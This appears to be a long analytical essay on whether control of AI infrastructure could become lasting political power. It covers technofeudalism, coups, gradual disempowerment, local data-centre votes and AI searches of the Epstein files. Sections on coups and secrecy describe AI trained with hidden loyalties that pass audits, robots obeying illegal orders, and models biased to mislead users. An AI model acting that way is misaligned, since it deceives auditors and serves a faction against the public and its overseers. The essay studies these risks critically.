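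Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities, reaches a similar conclusion from the right in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He likens technology chiefs and politicians to the barons and King John at Runnymede, where the barons forced the king to accept Magna Carta in 1215. Some of his evidence is poor. He says that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada, but such comparisons usually set a company's total market value against a country's annual output. He also quotes a former head of a Bay Area business group who says that chief executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees", which fits poorly with the comparison to feudal lords.

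Kotkin and Littlejohn both describe power that technology companies already have. *The Great Compression* (2026), the preprint that forecasts a neo-feudal order, argues that owning AI would create a new ruling class, because the owners would no longer need other people's work. States would lose much of the tax revenue they depend on as jobs disappeared. It predicts that states would then become subordinate to the owners, merge with them, or give way to owners who coordinate directly with one another. These outcomes are so different that almost any close relationship between a government and an AI company could count as confirmation.

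### The four features applied to AI

The first feature of a feudal order is public authority in private hands, and AI companies have little of it. They write rules for their users, investigate breaches and close accounts, which Littlejohn regards as the start of a private justice system. But users have agreed to a contract, the usual penalty is losing the service, and a court can overrule the company.

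Durand offers some more serious candidates for feudal power. The US Army has commissioned senior executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI as officers while they keep their company jobs. Amazon, Walmart, Facebook and X have planned their own digital currencies, which could weaken central banks if people used them widely instead of national money. Both cases bring companies closer to the work of government. But the state grants these powers and can withdraw them, whereas a French lord in the year 1000 held his own court because nobody could stop him.

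States can still give these companies orders, at least where the companies are based. The US government decides which chips Nvidia may export to China, and Durand himself says the Chinese Communist Party controls China's technology sector. Morozov complains that theories of technofeudalism leave out how much the American state did to build Silicon Valley through military spending and surveillance contracts.

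Smaller countries are in a weaker position, which "empire" would describe better than "feudalism". Morozov concedes that American firms have "all but colonized" some of them. Varoufakis points out that Amazon sells Europeans a "sovereign cloud" with European managers, but that an American law, the Cloud Act, still lets the US government access its data. A European ministry that uses it therefore depends on Washington as well as on Amazon.

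Dependence without a practical exit resembles feudalism more closely. The historian Henry Snow objects to the word "serf" because people leave platforms all the time. Varoufakis answers that the freedom to leave is only formal when leaving is so hard. Each is right about some customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another in minutes, and the number of competitive model developers has grown. A company that has built its operations on one cloud is much less free to leave. When Amazon's cloud failed in 2025, it disrupted about 2,000 companies, including the messaging service Signal and some banks, and few of them could have moved elsewhere in time.

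Frontier developers can add new suppliers, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing, but they still need at least one large supplier. This is quite like the rule of 847, under which a free man could choose his lord but had to have one. However, this dependence affects a few dozen companies rather than most of the population.

The medieval mill shows what makes a charge a rent. In many parts of Europe, lords built mills and ovens, required their tenants to use them, and charged for it. The mills took real investment and produced real flour, but the charge was a rent because tenants weren't allowed to grind their grain elsewhere. A company that spends heavily on infrastructure can therefore still collect rent, though a high price alone doesn't prove that it does. The test is how far the price would fall if customers could go to someone else.

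Nvidia's margins and this year's jump in GPU rental prices both suggest that chip owners are collecting extra income from scarcity, probably more than anyone else in AI. Some of that income should disappear as supply catches up, as it does after most shortages. The neo-feudal theory would fit better if the income lasted beyond that point because customers could not move their software to other chips. Model developers seem to collect much less, since they keep undercutting one another and some lose money.

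The last feature, personal loyalty in place of general law, is almost absent. Customers pay published prices or sign contracts that a court can enforce. Employees owe their companies little loyalty. The reviewer in American Affairs cites Durand's own remark that Silicon Valley staff give their employers no loyalty and get no security in return, and asks how that resembles a peasant tied to a lord's land.

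Loyalty does show up in the companies' dealings with the White House. When Donald Trump took office in January 2025, several of the richest technology chiefs stood near him. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* gives two readings of the scene, that the chiefs had captured the state or that they had come to pay it tribute. On the second reading, the relationship is somewhat feudal, but the president is the lord and the companies are his vassals.

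AI companies thus partly meet the conditions of dependence and rent, fall well short on public authority, and barely meet the condition of loyalty. "Oligopoly", a market with a few dominant sellers, describes their position better than "feudalism". This could change quickly if a government came to rely on a single company for policing, defence or benefit payments and could no longer replace it.

### The railroad comparison

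The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, proposes a more recent precedent, the American railroads of the late nineteenth century, or Gilded Age. He cites an estimate that AI data centres account for a larger share of American output than the railroads did at their height. Both industries need enormous sums before they earn anything, which keeps out most newcomers. Railroad owners could make land valuable or worthless by deciding where to put the tracks and stations. Zuckerman expects AI companies to have a similar but less visible influence as people come to rely on them for information. Gilded Age businessmen also formed trusts to charge monopoly prices and bribed politicians to allow it.

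The railroad and feudal comparisons both predict rich owners and dependent customers, so evidence of either doesn't help to choose between them. They differ in how much power the state keeps. Railroad companies bribed legislators because legislators could still hurt them, so if AI companies are like the railroads, they should spend heavily on lobbying and elections. If they are like feudal lords, they should increasingly not need to, because they would be making and enforcing the rules themselves. Kotkin prefers the feudal comparison, but the attitude he attributes to the technology chiefs is the one railroad owners had toward Washington. He says they are pleased that Trump wants only light supervision of AI, since a strong executive could get in their way.

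The railroad comparison also implies a financial crash, like those of 1873 and 1893, followed by reform. Zuckerman credits later reformers with the secret ballot, ballot initiatives and investigative journalism. Littlejohn, despite his title, also finds hope in this period, stressing the laws that made railroads "common carriers", with a duty to treat all customers fairly, and Theodore Roosevelt's success in strengthening the federal government against the corporations. The feudal comparison offers no similar path to reform, because in Littlejohn's account the great English nobles lost their power by killing one another in a civil war.

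The two patterns can overlap for a while. Gilded Age companies sometimes governed people. George Pullman's railroad-car company held something like a fief. It owned the Illinois town where its workers lived, and set the rents and many of the rules. In 1898 the state's supreme court ordered the company to sell the parts of the town it did not need for manufacturing.

We can't tell from the railroads whether this would work again. The reformers had the support of millions of farmers and workers, whom the railroads needed as customers and employees. If AI made most people's work unnecessary, its owners would have much less reason to give way.

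## How could control of infrastructure become lasting political power?

Governments, like the railroads, have needed the cooperation of people who might oppose them. The argument that AI will lead to neo-feudal power depends on AI ending the need for their cooperation as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

### What people can refuse

In March 1920 the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with several thousand soldiers, and Germany's elected government fled. A general strike then shut down much of the city, including its power supply. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay out the money he asked for. The coup collapsed within days. But the army's commanders had refused to fire on the rebels, so the power to refuse can also work against democracy.

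This dependence usually has its effect without any strike or mutiny. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish the explicit control people have over a state, such as voting, from the implicit control they have because the state can't function without them. They suspect that implicit control matters more. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Tax collection depends on most people paying without resistance, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police.

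### How automation could weaken each role

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete at nearly all mental work, including the jobs people would otherwise move to. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, people would lose most of their spending power along with their power to strike.

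Partial automation needn't weaken strikers. Suppose AI did 90% of the work of running an electricity grid, and people were still needed for the other 10%. A strike by those people could stop the whole grid, and there would be fewer of them to organise. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar similarly concedes that human labour could become more valuable, though perhaps only for a while, if the tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks. Most people would still lose bargaining power, because few of them would have the remaining jobs. But strikes would lose their force completely only if AI and robots did almost everything, including repairing the grid.

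Forecasts of when that might happen are unreliable. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of labour only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly reflects their wording.

A government that lives on taxes has a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and productive. If AI companies earned most of a country's income, they could also pay most of its taxes, and that reason would weaken. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine name this problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to govern their people badly. Political scientists call a country that lives on income from these resources a rentier state. Its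 rulers need enough workers to produce and export the oil, but they earn little by improving schools or courts for everyone else.

But oil states have turned out very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades afterwards, and both came to earn slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. Norway did well because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Its national oil fund now holds over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

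Rich democracies look more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea, but the successes of Norway and Oman don't show what happens when a government no longer needs its people at all. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so it still needs people who work and pay tax. Oman's rulers feared a revolt, which an army equipped with AI might be able to put down.

The resource curse is also a weak basis for a forecast. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what good institutions can do. The reader also found it implausible that AI would advance far enough to do every job but stop before becoming dangerous in itself.

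Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners, while AI companies sell largely to the public and to businesses that serve it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could eventually trade mainly with one another. That is conceivable but would require a far more automated economy than today's.

The comparison also assumes that governments can tax the AI companies. *The Great Compression* instead forecasts a neo-feudal outcome in which states lose their revenue. A government that lives on AI taxes can ignore the public, but if it can't collect those taxes, it may be too poor to control the companies' owners, who would then hold power instead.

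Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use their own judgement when they carry out laws, and can delay, object or resign. An AI system that obeyed its operators would do none of this. It also wouldn't take bribes, which is one reason governments will want it. Citizens might keep their elections and get better services but lose influence, because AI would write much of the law, apply it, and advise the politicians who were supposed to oversee the AI.

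Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could help the police break up a protest before it grew.

A usurper might not have to replace the whole army. 80,000 Hours notes that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Coups this small succeed when the rest of the army stays out. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and Kapp already had soldiers. To outlast the strike, he would have needed machines to run Berlin's power stations, the ministries and the central bank.

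### Three routes to concentrated power

Losing leverage would leave people unable to resist, but someone would still have to take power. 80,000 Hours describes three ways a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions.

One route to lasting political power is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to take over an existing institution. This could be a military coup with automated forces, or a slower process in which an elected leader replaces officials with obedient software and escapes the control of courts and parliament. In either case, the leader would need far fewer human accomplices, and fewer insiders could leak information.

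A company or country could also gain lasting political power by becoming so rich that it could buy influence over governments or ignore them. In the extreme case, it would outgrow the rest of the world combined. According to the profile, the leader would probably have to start with over half of world output, accept the loss of some foreign trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No company is close to that size. Walmart, which has the highest revenue of any company, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world output. OpenAI's annualised revenue in August was about 6% of Walmart's.

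The third route is interference with what people can know. AI companies could keep their most capable systems secret, or events could move too fast for outsiders to follow. People might also come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them, by design or by accident. Those with the best AI could run lobbying campaigns tailored to each legislator. According to the profile, this route is the least studied of the three and probably would not be enough alone.

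The routes reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. Whoever takes over a government or a leading company gains more wealth and control over information. A misinformed public is then less likely to object.

A fictional scenario in the profile shows how control of infrastructure could become lasting political power without a coup. In 2029 a company called Apex builds AI that does research as well as human scientists. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its computer systems. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 Apex and the company it merged with write most of the council's proposals and control what the other members read.

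Apex never detectably breaks the council's rules, which makes the story more believable than one about a robot army. It still makes the big assumptions that the government combines its AI suppliers into one project and that everyone else's AI is too weak to notice the bias. The council might have caught the bias if it had asked two independent developers to check the forecasts.

### Whose orders would the AI follow?

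Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) finds that the greatest danger of a power grab comes from heads of state, senior officers and the leaders of AI developers. It identifies three risk factors.

The first is AI that is loyal to an individual leader. People in a human workforce have different consciences and competing loyalties, but a developer could train a million copies of a model to obey the same person. This can start without a plot. In one of the report's examples, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

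Hidden loyalties are the second risk factor. An AI system could pass its tests and appear to serve the public while secretly working for whoever tampered with it. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Better testing might keep hidden objectives easy to detect. But auditors may not get enough access, and a developer far ahead of its competitors might build systems that nobody else's tools could examine properly.

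The third risk is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If only a few executives or officials could use an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking, they would have an advantage no rival could match. They could also use it to bring about the other two risks, because a developer that is far ahead can hide more from its auditors.

Ownership of infrastructure affects political power most directly through exclusive access. A company that only rents out compute can cut off a developer's supply but can't control the developer's models. Google has more control because it owns chips and trains its own models. A government could gain control of both chips and models by taking over the companies. Forethought warns against centralising AI development in a single project unless other risks make it necessary. More public control over AI could therefore reduce the risk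 of a coup by a company while increasing the risk of one by a president.

### What each step would need

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step in a chain like this does not support the whole chain. Handing decisions to AI, for instance, isn't a permanent loss of power if people can still take them back. The steps in the political argument need very different things:

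| Step | What it would need | Possible with present AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes lose their force | AI and robots that do nearly all work, including maintenance | No |
| Governments live mainly on taxes from AI companies | AI that does most paid work, and governments strong enough to tax its owners | No |
| Obedient AI replaces officials | Good office software, and a leader who can get past the courts and legislature | In part |
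| Obedient AI replaces soldiers | Large numbers of reliable autonomous weapons under one person's command | No |
| AI with hidden loyalties runs important institutions | Auditors who lack access, or a developer far ahead of them | Only crude versions |
| One company or country outgrows the world | A runaway lead that lasts for years | No |
| Owners use AI to bias advice and lobby | A popular assistant, money and some secrecy | Yes |

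Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three of its risk factors required AI much more advanced than what existed then. AI has improved a great deal since, mostly at computer work, so it is closer to replacing officials than soldiers or electricians. Developers already have a mild form of exclusive access because they use some models internally before releasing them, but several companies have comparable models.

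A long chain of uncertain steps is usually less likely than it sounds. If five steps each had a 70% chance and were independent, all five would happen only 17% of the time. The true figure here could be a good deal higher, because success at one step makes the others easier, and nobody has good estimates of the individual chances. Complete and permanent political power depends on AI that doesn't exist yet, but infrastructure owners could get their way more often than they should without any new technology.

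### Would it last?

Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, the people rebelled or a foreign power intervened. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could weaken all three checks. AI systems could go on enforcing a dead dictator's wishes. People with no labour to withhold and no useful weapons could not rebel, and if one state dominated the world, no foreign power could intervene.

This is the most speculative part of the argument. It assumes that AI will keep pursuing the same goals for generations, even as new versions replace old ones, but developers can't yet guarantee what goals a model has. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI systems could end up with the power, in which case the owners would lose it along with everyone else. That prospect may discourage some would-be dictators from trying. Foreign rivals would also remain a check as long as at least two states had comparable AI, as the United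 States and China do for now.

### Rivals, elites and resistance

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to a takeover. A developer can't exploit exclusive access if a rival sells something similar, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months in some fields. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken human control as well. A company that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in command of its weapons may fear a faster enemy. These pressures give every owner a reason to automate the jobs of people who could refuse orders.

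Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who would gain control, because each of them might end up under someone else's rule. This motive is strong and already exists, but it protects elites from one another better than it protects everyone else. A few dozen owners and officials could agree to share power among themselves and exclude the public.

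Ordinary people may resist too. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes companies growing richer and using the money to weaken opposition, while society slides towards disaster with hardly anyone fighting back. Jedlička thinks that people's expectations about AI will provoke movements, countermovements and possibly serious conflict before the technology gets that far, and that events could then take a different course or reverse.

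Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that people might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it because companies would use their economic power to shape policy and public opinion. The American elections of November 2026 gave some evidence on who is right.

### The vote on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. They defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed the industry. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments.

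Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. Several towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A training cluster can need hundreds of megawatts, so this limit keeps out the largest AI sites but allows small ones.

The score of 40 to 1 slightly exaggerates the industry's defeat, because nine of the measures were non-binding and local votes tend to happen where opponents have already organised. Still, 71% of Ohioans in an October poll by Bowling Green State University wanted a temporary ban on new construction. In polls a year earlier, most Americans were uninterested and the rest were evenly split, according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), an opinion piece that calls the backlash a "moral panic". So a public with no special expertise noticed a large AI build-out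 and organised against it within about a year, which fits Jedlička's view better than that of Kulveit and colleagues.

KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press story, cites a count by Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, which found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules for data centers and 12 supported bans or pauses. David Crowley, the Democrat who won in Wisconsin, had opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent took a harder line.

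Data centres were not a top issue for most voters, however, and rarely changed which candidates people chose. Heath (2026) reports in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* that nearly 71% of voters in Boulder City, Nevada, rejected data centres on a stretch of city-owned land, yet the same electorate comfortably re-elected a mayor who was open to having one. An analysis by the news site Heatmap, which Heath cites, found that communities fighting data centres mostly voted for their usual party.

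People also voted for reasons that had little to do with who controls AI. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land. A company that supplied its own power and ran quiet machines might win over many of these opponents without giving up any influence. But the votes do show a kind of leverage that automation would not remove, because a town's power over its land comes from law and would remain even if nobody in the town had a job.

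That power lasts only as long as higher governments respect it. The developer Townsite Solar 2 was interested in land owned by Boulder City before turning to federal land nearby. *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026), an article for a conservation group, describes what happened next. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved an 80-acre data centre there by amending a 2023 permit for a solar farm, without a public comment period or a new environmental review. In September an administrative judge froze the approval, finding that the Bureau had probably acted arbitrarily by treating the two projects as much the same. The Bureau then asked to withdraw the approval and reconsider. In December the project still faced legal and environmental scrutiny, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land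 tests oversight rules* (2026).

By late October the Bureau had received at least 16 more proposals for data centres on public land. Congress could go further and override local bans everywhere. Reason thinks state governments are unlikely to help the industry, but notes that the 1996 Telecommunications Act overrode local zoning rules. President Trump strongly supports data centres, but the Democrats' new majorities in Congress make a law overriding local bans less likely for now.

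Local bans on new data centres may even help the companies that already have the most compute. If new sites become scarce, existing data centres become more valuable, and newcomers have to rent from whoever built early. Hyperscalers can also look for land in another state or country more easily than small cloud companies can. Voters have shown they can slow construction, but whether that spreads control of AI or concentrates it further depends on who gets to build on the remaining sites.

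### The default path

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, accepts much of the case for worrying in his personal essay *All Watched Over* (July 2026). He starts from the finding that AI improves with more compute, data and power, so the best systems keep getting bigger and more expensive. The few who can afford them might capture most of the value. Governments and companies will also be tempted to hand decisions to AI for money or military advantage. Barak fears that concentration, in the hands of a few owners or of the AI itself, could be the "default path".

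Barak denies that control of infrastructure must inevitably become lasting political power. Computing power may determine how intelligent a system is, but not who controls the system or what they may do with it. Legislators and institutions can give up some efficiency to protect people's freedom. Barak also distrusts the argument that AI is so dangerous that only a government or a careful laboratory should have it. There were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists when the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records, but he thinks neither threat justified the loss of liberty. He doubts that anyone who centralises AI to get through a dangerous period would later give the power back.

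Barak's main historical example is only partly encouraging. In the 1960s, computers were huge machines that many on the left associated with the military. A group of hobbyists wanted small, cheap ones that anybody could own, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. But falling hardware costs helped the hobbyists, and Barak admits that the most advanced AI is getting more expensive. People who want to spread control over it will have to rely partly on law and accept some loss of performance.

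Barak argues that market forces won't make people cede control, because the economy is ultimately about what humans value. This is true while they have money to spend, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people might stop having it. The choice Barak describes is therefore easier to make now, while AI companies still depend on customers, employees and building permits, than it would be after full automation.

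## Could AI make institutional secrets impossible to keep?

Several routes to lasting political power depend on secrecy. A company can bias its assistant's advice only while users don't notice, and a model with a hidden loyalty is useful only until an auditor discovers that loyalty. If AI made this kind of manipulation too hard to hide, owning AI infrastructure would bring less power than in the neo-feudal forecasts.

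### How secrets could get harder to keep

The argument that AI could end institutional secrecy starts from the traces that institutions leave. A company that secretly keeps a factory running has to buy materials, use electricity, pay workers and ship goods. Its supplier, utility, bank and shipping company each keep part of the record. In the past, most of these records went unread because reading them took too long.

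AI makes it easy to read and compare records. In United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* (2026), rector Tshilidzi Marwala gives the example of a used-car seller who doesn't mention the car's past damage. Service histories, insurance records and the car's own sensor data may contradict the seller, and AI can spot inconsistencies that a buyer or even an inspector would miss. Marwala expects companies to face similar checks, running continuously instead of once a year at the audit.

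Comparing records reveals more than reading them one at a time. If a company says its factory is only a warehouse, that claim must fit the electricity bill, the payroll and the number of lorries at the gate. Sixty such traces form 1,770 pairs (60 × 59 / 2), and any pair could contradict the story. The LessWrong essay on the erosion of secrecy adds that lying also harms the organisation itself, since managers who plan with false figures keep finding that their plans don't match what happens.

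The essay also cites experiments in which two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Judges found the right answer more often as the debaters became more skilled, which suggests that a false position is harder to defend than a true one. But a debater needs the relevant facts to catch a lie, and an outsider arguing against a company may not have them.

Finally, records can outlast the tools they were hidden from. Someone who hid a payment in 2010 had to evade that year's search tools, but an investigator who still has the emails can search them with an AI model in 2026 and again with a better one in 2036. In Scientific American's *How Digital Transparency Became a Force of Nature* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the media researcher Deb Roy quote Joel Brenner, a former senior lawyer at the US National Security Agency, who compared secrets to radioactive isotopes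 and said the aim of security was now to slow their decay.

Dennett and Roy compare digital technology to a change that may have set off the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms over half a billion years ago. On one hypothesis, the shallow seas suddenly became much clearer. Eyes became useful, and animals that had lived in murky water had to adapt or die. Armies, churches, banks and governments also developed in murky conditions, when most knowledge was local and secrets were easy to keep.

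The comparison leaves room for hiding, since prey evolved shells and camouflage once predators could see. Dennett and Roy expect institutions to release "chaff", floods of false information like the metal scraps that aircraft drop to confuse radar. They expect better search engines to detect it and institutions to respond with more convincing chaff. They also think some secrecy is necessary. For example, schools have to protect exam papers, and governments have to hold back economic statistics until they can release them to everyone at once.

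They expect exposure to put the most pressure on companies whose customers can easily switch, and the least on governments. If so, it would put less pressure on an AI company with locked-in customers than on a shoe brand.

The argument also applies better to lies than to silence, because evidence can contradict a false story. A company that refuses to comment only has to keep the evidence away from people who might read it.

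### Sixty traces

Suppose a secret leaves sixty traces, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that none does is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the secret comes out about 95% of the time.

These numbers are invented, but they show why cheap reading could matter. If each trace had a 1% chance of exposing the secret, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 45%. A better model could read the same stored traces and, by raising the chance per trace from 1% to 5%, turn a secret that usually survives into one that almost never does.

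The result depends heavily on the word "independently". If all sixty traces sit in one company's database, and the company can lock or wipe it, they stand or fall together. The chance of exposure then stays near 5%, however many traces there are. The table gives some cases in between, counting each holder's records as a single 5% chance:

| Who holds the sixty traces | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
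| Sixty separate holders | 95% |
| Twelve holders | 46% |
| Three holders | 14% |
| One holder | 5% |

Concentrated control of AI infrastructure moves the world toward the lower rows of this table. If thousands of businesses store their own records with the same three cloud companies, those companies have a lot of influence over who can analyse the records. If nearly every auditor and newspaper uses the same two or three models to read those records, they will tend to miss the same things, and a developer could deliberately train its model to overlook something.

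This is why the LessWrong essay has to assume that sensors, data and AI stay spread out. Another of its three assumptions, that forgery detection keeps up with forgery, partly depends on the first. A forger with AI can easily produce sixty false records, but planting them with sixty separate holders is much harder than editing one archive. The remaining assumption, which is unproven, is that lies become relatively harder to sustain as data grows. The 1,770 pairs make this plausible, but only if somebody checks them.

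Outside evidence about AI companies themselves is mostly about their hardware, such as the sales figures behind Epoch AI's ownership estimates. What a company trains its models to do leaves hardly any trace outside its own machines.

Making traces easy to check also produces false accusations. Suppose an innocent company leaves sixty traces too, and each has a 1% chance of looking like evidence of guilt. By the same arithmetic, 45% of innocent companies will look guilty at least once. Investigators can protect them by making an accusation only when at least two traces suggest guilt. This would cut false alarms to 12% and still catch 81% of the real secrets, though again only if the traces are independent.

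### How the Epstein files came out

A large test of these ideas came in 2026, when journalists and volunteers used AI to search millions of pages about Jeffrey Epstein, an American financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking.

Jeffrey Epstein's crimes were a poorly kept secret, and exposing them did not require AI. Nearly two decades ago, several underage girls told the police and the FBI that he had paid them for sexualised massages, but the US attorney in Miami still approved a deal that spared him federal prosecution. The *Miami Herald* reporter Julie K. Brown drew attention to the deal in 2018, and federal prosecutors charged Epstein the next year.

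The government's own evidence, including Epstein's correspondence with powerful people, remained secret. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it would release no more of it. Only the government therefore had the most important evidence, and outside AI models could not read it.

Congress made the Justice Department release the Epstein files. A majority of the House of Representatives signed a petition that forced a vote against the wishes of its leaders, and on 18 November the House passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act by 427 votes to 1. The Senate agreed unanimously, and President Trump, who had called the files a "hoax", signed the Act the next day. It gave the department 30 days to release them.

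The department missed that deadline and released the files in stages. On 30 January 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) published over 3 million more pages, along with more than 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million pages. More than 500 lawyers and other reviewers had checked those pages.

### Searching three million pages

The files were in no identifiable order and included countless duplicates, according to *Powerful people, random redactions* (Fowler and Diaz, 2026).

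Volunteers had practised on an earlier, smaller release. In 2025 the House Oversight Committee put about 33,000 pages online, mostly as loose images in a badly organised folder. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes how a Reddit user had a language model transcribe the images, join pages into documents and index every person, place and date. The database covered more than 8,100 files. Some transcripts were gibberish, probably because the scans were blurred.

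The tools for the larger release were more ambitious. *AI-Powered Epstein Files Research Databases and Data Explorers*, a list on the legal research blog beSpacific, includes a database of about 1.4 million documents with transcribed audio and video. Another tool, Jmail, displays Epstein's emails in the style of a Gmail inbox. Its makers have reported 25 million visitors since the January release, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford.

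Newsrooms built their own systems because the department's search page was poor. The *New York Times* made tools that scanned all three million pages, searched by meaning instead of exact wording, and extracted text from images and recordings. Its reporters started with about 30 names and treated whatever the AI found as a tip to check. George Zornick of the *Guardian* told the Reuters Institute that AI could misread context or overstate someone's connection to Epstein, so reporters should use it only as a starting point.

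Resignations, arrests and a corruption charge quickly followed. PBS News' *Chairman of prominent law firm Paul Weiss resigns after release of emails* (2026) reports that Brad Karp resigned as chairman of the firm. Goldman Sachs's top lawyer, Kathryn Ruemmler, and the head of the Dubai ports company DP World, Sultan Ahmed bin Sulayem, also resigned, as did at least ten other prominent people. Norwegian authorities charged a former prime minister, Thorbjørn Jagland, with corruption. British police arrested the former Prince Andrew, now Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, and the politician Peter Mandelson on suspicion of misconduct in public office. These arrests do not establish guilt, and appearing in the files is not evidence of a crime.

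### What AI contributed

The law was essential because without it the files would have stayed on government servers, out of reach of better search tools. Passing it also took political courage. None of the four Republicans who signed the petition will sit in the next Congress, though the files were not the only reason.

AI's contribution is harder to identify. It seems to have played little part in the most dramatic lead, an email suggesting that Andrew had shared confidential documents with Epstein. The BBC got the email from a listener, who told an interviewer that she had searched for initials, shortened names and places. The BBC's own team also relied on well-chosen keywords. Searching for a famous name doesn't require AI either, once the text is readable.

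AI probably sped up the work and let many more people take part. Language models can transcribe bad scans that older software can't read, and searching by meaning helps when nobody knows which words to look for. Kirsten Danis of the *Times* called that problem the real challenge and compared the archive to a "vast dark cave". But reporters still had to confirm each finding by other means, such as checking an emailed invitation against a flight log, and this took longer than the search.

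A letter in the files also illustrates cross-checking. Epstein had supposedly sent it from jail to Larry Nassar, a sports doctor convicted of sexual abuse, but it was postmarked in northern Virginia three days after Epstein died in jail in Manhattan. The department called the letter a fake. Anyone could find these contradictions, with or without AI, because the forger had no control over the postmark or the date of Epstein's death.

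### What stayed hidden

The department had identified over 6 million pages that might fall under the Act, but released about 3.5 million. It said the rest were duplicates, were legally privileged, depicted violence or were unrelated to the case. In March it released 16 pages that it said staff had wrongly coded as duplicates. The pages concerned an unproven accusation against the president, who is in charge of the department.

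A volunteer scan in February, which beSpacific lists, found that 78,234 documents, or 5.7% of those the department had published, were no longer on its website. At least some of these removals had innocent reasons. The department had already announced that it was withdrawing about 9,500 documents to hide victims' details, and it later restored about 50,000 files after a review. Still, the volunteers could notice the gap because they knew what the department had originally published. That is a benefit of having many holders, though checking for dead links doesn't require AI.

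Members of Congress could read uncensored files, but only in a room at the department, which logged their searches. Attorney General Pam Bondi then came to a hearing with a page headed with one congresswoman's name and "Search History." The department said it kept logs to protect victims. Lawmakers from both parties objected that the department should not monitor the people checking on it.

The censoring was erratic. Fowler and Diaz found that the same slide presentation appeared six times with different parts blacked out, so a reader could fill in some gaps in one copy from another. In some documents from December, people could recover blacked-out text by copying and pasting it. In November the House Oversight Committee, which the president's party controls, accused his administration of concealing the names of alleged co-conspirators while failing to protect victims, according to the Associated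 Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

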